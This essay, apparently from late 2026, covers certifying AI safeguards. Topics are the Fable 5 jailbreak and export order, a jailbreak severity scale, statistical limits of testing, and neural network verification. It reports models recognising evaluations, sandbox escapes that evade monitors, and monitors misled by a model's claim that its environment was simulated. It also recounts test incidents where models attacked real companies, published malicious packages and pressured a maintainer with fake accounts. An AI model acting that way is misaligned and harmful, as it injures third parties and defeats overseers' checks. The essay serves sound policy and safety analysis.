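Claude Fable 5 had something like a behavioral guarantee, but it wasn't certified. Outsiders had helped with the testing, but none had vouched for a stated failure rate. Neither Anthropic nor the government had said publicly how serious a failure would justify withdrawing the model.

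### The bypass and the order

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power, soon found a way around the safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. After the government learned of their report, Anthropic received a letter from the Department of Commerce on June 12 barring all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

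The government and Anthropic described the bypass very differently. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's version, as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks described a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and said the government imposed the controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only minor, already known vulnerabilities.

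Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. If that's right, the bypass gave an attacker nothing they couldn't have gotten from other public models. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made much the same point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

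This is a strong reply to the claim that the Amazon findings were dangerous in themselves, but a weaker one to concerns about the filter. Anthropic itself rates the model behind the filter as better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and a bypass that produces something trivial might produce something worse with more work.

Anthropic's answer to this worry depends on how it tuned the classifiers. It deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, which created a safety margin around the dangerous ones. A jailbreak can get into this margin, producing an answer the classifier should have blocked, without reaching the dangerous behavior. Anthropic had made the margin much wider for Fable than for any earlier model, and it judged that the Amazon bypass fell inside it. A simple count of successful jailbreaks can therefore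 mislead, because a cautious developer that blocks more harmless requests also gives testers more ways to succeed.

### The fix and its price

The government allowed the less protected model, Mythos 5, back first. On June 26 it approved the model for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). For that group, officials relied on who the users were rather than on what the model would refuse to do.

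Fable needed a different solution because Anthropic couldn't vet the general public. The company trained a new classifier on the behavior in Amazon's report, and the classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. How much protection that gives depends heavily on how often an attacker can try again. Fable also began flagging harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't publish a figure for this increase, so it's hard to tell how much useful work the fix blocked.

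Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

If CAISI thought well of the old safeguards too, its tests can't fully explain why the order ended. The Atlantic Council reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the letter lifting the controls that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models, report malicious activity, and restrict Mythos 5 to approved US organizations. Anthropic also promised designated agencies early access to its most capable models and their safeguards. The government therefore got continuing commitments from Anthropic as well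 as a better filter, and it hasn't explained how much each influenced its decision.

### A scale for jailbreaks

Sacks and Anthropic had no shared measure for settling their disagreement about the bypass. Software companies have long scored ordinary vulnerabilities by severity, but AI developers had no agreed way to score jailbreaks, and governments had no agreed threshold for stepping in. Anthropic has proposed a scale with four criteria, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The last column applies the criteria to the Amazon bypass, using what Anthropic has disclosed about it.

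| Criterion | A jailbreak scores high if | The Amazon bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It takes even experts well beyond what existing tools can do | Low, if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many different offensive tasks | Low, by Anthropic's description |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes little skill or effort to turn it into an attack | Unclear. The prompting seems to have been easy, but the flaws were minor |
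| Discoverability | People can easily find or work out the technique | Possibly high, since it resembled a routine request from a defender |

The bypass seems to score low on what an attacker would gain and perhaps high on how easy it was to find. Its severity depends on how the scores are combined, which Anthropic's outline doesn't specify. Adding them could make an easy but useless jailbreak look alarming. Multiplying them would work better in this case, because a jailbreak that provides no new capability would score zero however easy it was to find.

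Capability gain also changes over time, because the same jailbreak scores lower once other public models catch up. Testers can score it only by measuring what both the jailbroken model and its rivals can do, so a regulator that used the scale to judge failures of behavior would still need good capability tests.

Developers have an obvious conflict of interest when they write the scale by which others will judge their failures. That may be tolerable when the scale is used to decide which bug to fix first, but it is less tolerable when the scale is used to decide when a government may shut a product down. The Atlantic Council argues that Commerce should publish its own criteria, including how severe a problem must be to count as a national emergency rather than a patchable bug.

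A scale would be of limited use without an option between ignoring a problem and shutting a model down. Rasser (2026) complains in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government has no proportionate remedies. One was arguably available in June, when Anthropic was already sending most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Officials could have asked it to do the same with anything resembling security work until the new classifier was ready. A determined user might have disguised some requests, but everyone else would have kept a working product. Instead, the order also took the models away from defenders, which CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, counts among its main drawbacks.

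### Licensing without a licensing law

Ten days before the Commerce letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He told agencies to build a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models, and the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers of covered models can then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), none of this authorizes a mandatory license.

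The designation, as the order describes it, depends on capability alone and not on safeguards, so Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, would presumably be treated the same. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that cybersecurity is the right field for such a threshold, because a model either exploits a real vulnerability or doesn't. A success does show that the model has the capability, but a failure may only mean that the testers didn't draw it out, and keeping the benchmark classified doesn't fix that. The article mainly objects that the scheme can't bind a developer that declines to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise warns of gaps if major developers decline.

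In practice, developers haven't had much freedom to decline. On June 26, with Fable still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said officials had asked for the limited release after it showed them its plans and the model's capabilities. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. OpenAI didn't attribute the delay to a jailbreak, so this looks more like a pure capability restriction than the Fable order did. The reasons for clearing the model are not public either.

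The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to a licensing regime, even if none of them does so alone. The think tank is a frequent critic of the president, but it accepts that another administration might have acted against Anthropic's models too. Its larger objection is to the secrecy. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and didn't publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found in mid-October that it was still unpublished, and that outsiders didn't know which models it covered or who could see it. (Adam Conner wrote both pieces, so they're one voice rather than two.)

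A secret standard may be a bigger obstacle to certification than a strict one. A certifier can't test a model against criteria it hasn't seen, and the public can't tell whether a model came back because it passed.

### Was access to Fable an export?

Commerce relied on export law, which had no known previous use in controlling access to an AI model. Its letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets officials require one company to get a license for an export without the usual public rulemaking. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by customers in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreign nationals from every country.

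The legal dispute is about what a chatbot user receives. Under export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it, but only if the technology is "released." A Fable user gets answers to prompts but never sees the weights. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, though it could argue that the risk of distillation makes access equivalent to release. The essay finds this argument strained. The same rules don't treat giving compiled software to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. At least one company sued over the order on June 23.

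Rozenshtein finds the authority more plausible, at least for particular outputs. An answer containing information needed to develop a controlled cyber weapon might itself count as controlled technology. But he points out that using this theory to justify cutting off all foreign access could depend on whether Anthropic's filters work. If they reliably stop the dangerous answers, there is little left to control. The case for a sweeping restriction therefore depends on evidence about behavior, although the officials who imposed it didn't have to publish any. According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau responsible, told a House committee that other agencies had not conducted a review and that none was required.

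### A success for behavioral fixes, or a warning?

Supporters of behavioral guarantees can fairly claim that a behavioral fix ended a capability restriction. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out that Fable can still find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and the new filter only redirects the request. Yet from July 1 people around the world could use Fable, while Mythos 5 stayed with approved American organizations. This is an unusually clean comparison for policy because the two share one model, so the difference in access can be explained by their safeguards but not by their capability.

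One narrow failure was enough to trigger the restriction three days after release, even though testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially stop all new releases of frontier models. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, asked whether the government now has a kill switch for every vulnerability that surfaces. The repair offers limited reassurance, since a classifier trained on one known technique may do nothing to stop the next one.

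The trouble seems to have been that officials expected more than Anthropic offered. Anthropic had said openly that some jailbreaks would work, so its claim was at most a statistical guarantee, with no failure rate specified. Officials treated it more like an absolute guarantee. If the two sides had agreed on a tolerable failure rate and a severity threshold before the launch, the Amazon report could have been checked against those limits, though the shutdown might still have happened.

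This one case supports only limited conclusions. The Pentagon had already labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a separate dispute, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. Rozenshtein notes reports that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities. If the conflict over Fable was partly political, its resolution may have been too, which would make the model's return weaker evidence that officials will accept a good filter from another developer.

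### The November pause

By the autumn, Anthropic was holding back models on its own initiative. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published on November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued that whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack depends on its developer's safeguards and how well the developer tests them. He disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which he wrote were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

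The same essay announced a separate decision to delay training the company's next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that Amodei denied any incident had prompted the delay.

The pause on releases is consistent with CAISI's favorable view of Fable's safeguards in June. A filter that misses one attack in a thousand may be good enough for one model but not for a stronger one, because each miss can do more damage and more attackers will think it worth looking for one. A certificate for Fable's classifiers therefore couldn't simply carry over to its successor, even if Anthropic reused them unchanged. The company is in effect using capability to set how good a model's safeguards must be, rather than as a reason to withhold the model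 forever.

It also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while strengthening monitoring and controls. A certificate for a public chat service wouldn't have covered that internal use.

These decisions cost Anthropic money, so they are more believable evidence of what it thinks its classifiers can do. But Anthropic judged those classifiers itself, and it will decide when they are good enough. No published federal rule requires a competitor with an equally capable model to wait until its classifiers are equally good.

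## How much can testing certify?

An outside certifier judging whether a model's safeguards are good enough would have to rely mainly on tests, as Anthropic did. For ordinary use, the certifier can use standard statistics to calculate how much a test with no failures proves. The same result proves less if people attack the model or if the model can recognize a test.

### What a clean result proves

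Suppose a system fails on a share p of requests, and a tester draws n requests independently from the distribution that the certificate covers. The chance that all n go well is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A system that often failed would rarely get through such a test. The 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would happen only 5 percent of the time. To find it, set the expression equal to 0.05 and take natural logarithms:

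n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which leaves

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It produced the 0.1 percent bound for Lantern's chat service, which passed 3,000 tests. Each tenfold improvement in the bound takes ten times as many tests:

| Failure rate to certify | Clean tests needed | Failures still allowed per day at a billion requests |
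|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1 |

One failure during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. Current practice is near the top of the table. Standard evaluations use hundreds to thousands of queries (Jones, Tong and colleagues, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025), while deployed models process billions a day.

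Sending three million requests to a chatbot is affordable, but in practice another model would have to judge the answers. If this grader detects only a share s of the failures, the bound becomes 3/(s × n), so a grader that misses half of the failures doubles the bound. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) faced this problem when it counted how often models cheat on its tests. It refined its automatic monitor several times and still treats the counts as lower bounds.

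The bound also assumes that the developer runs the test only once. A system whose true failure rate is 3/n has a 5 percent chance of a clean result. If its developer ran the test 20 times with fresh samples, the developer would have a 64 percent chance of getting at least one clean result to show a regulator. A certifier therefore needs a record of every attempt.

### The same limit for aircraft and cars

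In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered flight software that should fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes three billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 34 years on 10,000 of them. They also rejected the shortcut of running several separately written programs side by side and multiplying their failure probabilities. Different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and nobody could show that the failures were independent without the testing that the shortcut was supposed to avoid. The same objection applies to a developer who multiplies the failure rates of a model's refusal training and its filter.

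Littlewood and Strigini (1993) state the limit more intuitively in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If you start with practically no opinion about a program's failure rate and it runs for some number of hours without failing, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. For Lantern's service, that means roughly even odds of at least one violation in the next 3,000 requests.

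The best-known estimate of how much testing a safety guarantee requires concerns self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it was no deadlier than American drivers, who cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Strictly speaking, any software update during that time would restart the count.

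Chatbots are easier to test than cars because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. For failures that happen by chance in ordinary use, testing can establish a failure rate below one in a million, which would be a good certificate for many products. But that bound doesn't cover failures caused by users who deliberately try to make a chatbot fail, a problem that road conditions don't pose for cars.

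### An attacker chooses the inputs

The rule of three applies only when inputs come from a fixed distribution, and attackers' inputs don't. A certifier can draw test attacks from a collection of known jailbreaks, but the resulting bound covers only attacks like those in the collection.

The formula for a model's repeated attempts also applies to an attacker who never learns anything and simply keeps trying. If a filter stops 99 percent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 works is

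1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent

The example is close to a real one, since the classifier that Anthropic added to bring back Fable 5 blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Even if the filter stopped 99.9 percent of attempts, the chance that at least one of 300 attempts would succeed is 26 percent. To keep that chance below 5 percent, the filter would have to stop about 99.98 percent of attempts, and a certifier would need about 17,500 test attacks, all blocked, to show that it does.

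Independence is only an approximation here too. Suppose two filters each stop 99 percent of attempts on average. The first has a 1 percent chance of passing any attempt, while the second always blocks 99 percent of prompts and always passes the other 1 percent. Someone who sends one prompt 300 times has a 95 percent chance of getting through the first filter at least once, but only a 1 percent chance with the second. Someone who sends 300 unrelated prompts has a 95 percent chance with either. Once someone posts a working prompt for the second filter on a forum, everyone who copies it gets through every time. Real filters are probably somewhere in between, so the blocking rate alone doesn't determine how much protection users get.

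A developer can also limit the number of tries. If it suspends an account after ten blocked attempts, the attacker's chance with that account falls to about 10 percent, though attackers can open more accounts.

It may make more sense to certify how much work an attack takes. In December 2025 the UK government summarized AISI's findings in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Testers could bypass the safeguards of every system they tried, so no developer could truthfully have offered an absolute guarantee. But the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. A certificate could specify that a skilled team failed to find a universal jailbreak in, say, 200 hours. This would help a regulator, but it would quickly become outdated as attackers got better tools,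 and it wouldn't protect anyone after the first team succeeded and published its method.

### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

A tester who only counts bad answers discards information about how close the model came to giving one in the other tests. Researchers have developed ways to use that information.

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, start with what they call a query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model gives a harmful answer when somebody asks that exact question. A query that gets a refusal almost every time may still have a probability of one in a thousand. For n queries with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

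1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The riskiest few queries usually account for much of this total, and a small test is unlikely to include them. The method therefore extrapolates. It converts each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and relies on a result from extreme value theory, the statistics of rare maximums. For many distributions, if S is the share of queries that score above ψ, then among the highest scores

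ln S ≈ aψ + b

The researchers fit this straight line to the ten riskiest queries in the test and extend it. As an invented example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and on the fitted line it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, to about 2.7 and then 1.8. The riskiest query in 100,000 would get a harmful answer about once in 60 tries, even though the test with 1,000 queries might never have produced one.

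The researchers tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. In a wider set of trials that forecast the single riskiest query, 72 percent of the forecasts were that close, and about a third were too low. The average error in those trials was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off.

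That is good enough to warn a developer of trouble before release, but hardly enough to certify that there won't be any. The method also assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution and that attackers don't adapt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) extends the approach to queries that testers haven't seen. If a share F of all queries carries a risk below some limit, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds the limit is 1 − Fⁿ. With F at 99.9 percent and 1,000 new queries, that is 63 percent. The study tested this on 7,725 queries, using 30 percent for evaluation and the rest to stand in for real use. But the queries were 309 questions paraphrased 25 times each, so the stand-ins differed from the evaluation queries much less than a new kind of attack would.

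A second line of research looks inside the model. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion using only 65,536 runs of the model, far too few to see most of these events even once. Their more successful approach was importance sampling, in which the tester favors inputs that are likely to cause the rare output, then reduces the weight of each result to correct for this. For example, if a failure requires a word that appears in one input in a million, the tester can put the word in half of the test inputs and weight each failure by two millionths.

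Importance sampling works only if the search finds inputs that cause the failure. If one hidden phrase triggers the failure and the search never comes near it, the estimate will probably be zero. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried extrapolating from the model's internal activity. In one version, they split the internal state from each run into two parts, treated the parts as independent, and paired every first part with every second part. That turned 65,536 real runs into about four billion artificial ones. Importance sampling did better than extrapolation, and both did better than plain counting.

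These tests used tiny models, with one to four layers, and the "behavior" was producing one particular token from random text. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) improves the method by breaking a rare event into a chain of more common ones, so a probability of one in 100 million can become eight steps of one in ten. It also proposes a better way to score estimates, because underestimates can hide a real danger and overestimates waste effort. The target is still a single token, which is much simpler than a behavior such as helping someone attack a hospital.

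All of these methods get more from each test by assuming something about the shape of the tail, the reach of a search, or the independence of a model's internal parts. The rule of three needs none of these assumptions. If a certificate relied on one of these methods, its stated confidence would hold only if the method's assumption did, and the certifier would have to report that assumption.

### When the model recognizes the test

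Every bound so far also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. This may not hold if the model has test awareness, meaning that it recognizes it is probably being evaluated. It might then behave better than it would in use, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars polluted less when their software detected an emissions test.

Models now often suspect that they are being tested. AISI published its findings on recent models on December 2 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技, reports that in 96 percent of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem.

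A worst case shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model suspects a share a of the tests, behaves perfectly in those, and suspects nothing in real use. Only the remaining tests provide any evidence, and the bound becomes

3 / ((1 − a) × n)

If Mythos 5.2 considers that it may be in a test in 96 percent of tests, and only the other 4 percent count as evidence, then 3,000 clean tests support a failure rate of at most 2.5 percent instead of 0.1 percent. This is surely too pessimistic, since the model may consider that it is in a test without concluding that it is, and may behave the same way regardless. But a certifier who wants to use the 0.1 percent figure needs evidence that the model does behave the same way.

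Anthropic's published results don't settle the question. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examines the company's safety report on Mythos 5.2. Anthropic looked for test awareness in its audits using interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity. The tools linked this awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43 percent of the transcripts, compared with 36, 35 and 32 percent for three earlier models. The post criticizes the report for not estimating whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, and by how much. That criticism seems fair, because a certifier would need this estimate to correct the bound.

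*Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's controlled tests, Mythos 5.2 was less inclined than earlier models to leave its sandbox, the closed environment that limits what a program can reach. The model also showed more test awareness, so some of the improvement could come from better recognition of tests. Without the missing estimate, outsiders can't tell how much.

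凤凰网科技 also describes an AISI experiment on whether models could break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 percent of runs. When it tried, it escaped the weakest sandbox without an alarm 45 percent of the time, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. This is compatible with Anthropic's result, because Anthropic measured the model's tendency to leave the sandbox, while AISI measured how often it succeeded when it tried. A certificate based on the lower tendency would cover a model that has become better at escaping.

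### The tests that reached real systems

A series of accidents in 2026 gave rare evidence of how models behave when a test turns out to be real. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three cases it found, and the company added a fourth in September. In all four, the prompt stated that the exercise was a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

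| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in the main public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used one company's leaked credentials to enter its database | Noted early on that this would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation |
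| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of its data | Recognized that the company was real and carried on |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |

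In July Anthropic regarded the incidents mostly as operational failures, since the models had been misinformed, but by September it had changed its mind. It reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model mostly continued the attack, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had read the evidence in whatever way let it finish the task. The usual worry is that models behave better when they believe they are being tested, but that belief may have made this model behave worse. A certifier therefore can't simply assume that test awareness makes results too favorable and add a margin.

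The incidents also show that behavior that is very rare on average can be common in particular situations. The first three cases that Anthropic found involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, though this is only a rough rate because the runs were neither independent nor designed to measure this. When Anthropic rebuilt the situation that Mythos 5 had faced, the model was willing to take a severely harmful action, the same kind of behavior, in roughly 80 percent of runs. A certificate based on the larger set of runs would have been accurate but would not have helped the security company whose database the model entered.

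Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted scope, but it has since added one. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in roughly 30 percent of runs of the rebuilt scenario, always after stating that the environment was simulated. Because they were right about that, Anthropic is cautious about what the lower rate means for real-world behavior.

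AISI also had an accident in its tests, though it had deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). No real-world harm resulted.

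Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later recreated the situation in simulation, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often attacked even in cases where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. They advise counting bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning treats the people involved as simulated. A developer seeking certification therefore shouldn't be able to have a failure removed from the record because the model thought it was only a test.

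### Can monitoring fill the gap?

Some critics go further and argue that testing before release can't support regulation at all. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) compare AI benchmarks with crash tests. If a car protects its passengers at 100 kilometers an hour, engineers can expect it to do so at lower speeds, because they know from physics which factors matter. Nobody has an equivalent theory for language models, so a good score on one set of questions doesn't guarantee a good score on the next.

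To demonstrate this, they took 160 dangerous requests and wrote each in 20 ways, changing details such as capital letters and punctuation but not the meaning. They gave every version to 11 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Most models' safety scores varied by at least 5 percentage points depending on the format, and Mixtral 8x7B's varied by as much as 20. Some of this is probably chance, since 5 percent of 160 requests is only eight answers, but a 20-point difference is hard to explain that way. These are also small models by the standards of late 2026.

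The experiment is a good argument against certifying a model on a fixed list of questions, but a weaker one against statistical bounds, because a certifier can randomize the wording along with everything else. The crash-test comparison is harder to answer, because a bound applies only to the distribution the certifier sampled, and without a theory of how the model works, nobody can tell how far the result extends beyond it.

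The usual reply is to keep measuring after release. In *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, the computer scientist Stoica (2026) accepts that no one can foresee every task and tool a system will meet, including tools that don't exist yet when it is tested. He wants continuous, independent assessment of what systems do in the real world, in addition to baseline certification before release. Drivers and doctors similarly have to qualify first and are then subject to oversight and liability. Stanovsky and colleagues are closer to this position than their title suggests, since they recommend human oversight and audits of real outputs for high-risk uses.

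Monitoring solves two of the problems with tests, because it uses the real distribution of requests and provides an enormous sample. At a billion requests a day, a failure rate of one in a million produces 1,000 failures daily, so a monitor that detected only a tenth would find about 100 on the first day.

But someone has to look, and the 2026 incidents went unnoticed for months. Anthropic found the first three in late July, and the earliest of them dated from April. The fourth happened in January and came to light in August. Neither of the first two victims Anthropic reached had detected anything. When the company later ran newer monitors on the old transcripts, its live blocking monitors caught the behavior reliably. Separate monitors that read the models' reasoning afterward missed the Mythos 5 case, because the monitor accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

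Monitoring may get harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's December findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected. For example, without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve math problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. A monitor can't read reasoning that a model doesn't write down. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehavior that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

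A regulator could combine the two kinds of evidence by requiring developers to release a system in stages. After 3,000 clean tests, a developer might serve a few thousand vetted users under close monitoring, then three million requests, and expand further only if the failure rate stayed within the limit. Each stage would test the system on real inputs before the next. This seems a reasonable way to certify a system against insults, bad medical advice or leaked personal data, because an early failure does limited damage and the developer can fix the cause. It is much less suitable for help with a biological weapon, because the first failure detected may already cause the harm that the certificate was meant to prevent.

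## How much can mathematical proof certify?

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs, including attacks nobody has thought of, while a test covers only the inputs somebody tried or others drawn from the same distribution. In principle, a proof could therefore support an absolute guarantee. Researchers can already prove useful things about small neural networks, but their proofs about language models are much narrower. For the harms that worry lawmakers most, it's still unclear exactly what a proof would have to show.

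### How to verify a small network

A verification problem consists of a neural network with fixed weights, an input region, and a property that the output should have. A program called a verifier tries to prove that every input in the region gives an output with that property. If it doesn't succeed, it may find a counterexample or run out of time.

The difficulty comes from bends in the function the network computes. Many networks consist of units that add up their weighted inputs and output the total, or zero if the total is negative. This operation, max(0, x), is called a ReLU. Suppose a toy network has one input x and adds the outputs of two such units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and the goal is to prove that the sum never exceeds 1.5 for any x from −1 to 1.

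1. **Bound propagation.** The verifier sends ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Each unit's value lies between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 0 and 2. This is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it ignores the fact that the two units can't both reach 1 for the same input.
2. **Branching.** The verifier splits the problem into cases. If x is at least 0, the second unit outputs 0 and the sum is at most 1. If x is negative, the first unit outputs 0 and the sum is again at most 1. The property therefore holds for every input in the region.

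The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that methods based on ranges work well in practice but can make "stupid mistakes" when the ranges are too wide. Branching corrects these mistakes, but each unit can double the number of cases. With 300 units, there can be up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits.

In practice a verifier can skip most of them. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) examined 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLU units, took in five measurements, such as the distance to another aircraft and the speeds of both aircraft, and scored five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Engineers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but this left the situations between those encounters unchecked.

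The researchers proved that 42 of the networks would never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. They proved another property for 41 networks in about 110 hours total, but the verifier ran out of time on four more. The verifier also found a fault in one network, whose advice for a particular input contradicted the table of correct answers it was meant to replace.

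The team had specified that when the other aircraft was far away and much slower, "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score. The verifier found violations in 35 networks. The researchers then decided that this behavior was acceptable, because the networks tended strongly to repeat their previous advice. The verifier had worked correctly, but the specification was wrong, even though experts on the subject had written it for networks with only five inputs and five outputs.

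### What verifiers could handle in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results of the field's annual competition. The main track had 3,373 problems on 467 networks. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branching, solved 3,164 of them, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in the rest. Each ACAS Xu problem had a time limit of about two minutes.

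| Network | Parameters | What the verifier has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | The same class for every point in a box around a sentence and its paraphrases |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Suitable advice across a range of positions and speeds |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The same label if every pixel value changes by up to 1/255 |
| Power grid controllers | 4,000 to 680,000 | Only small violations of grid limits when demand varies |
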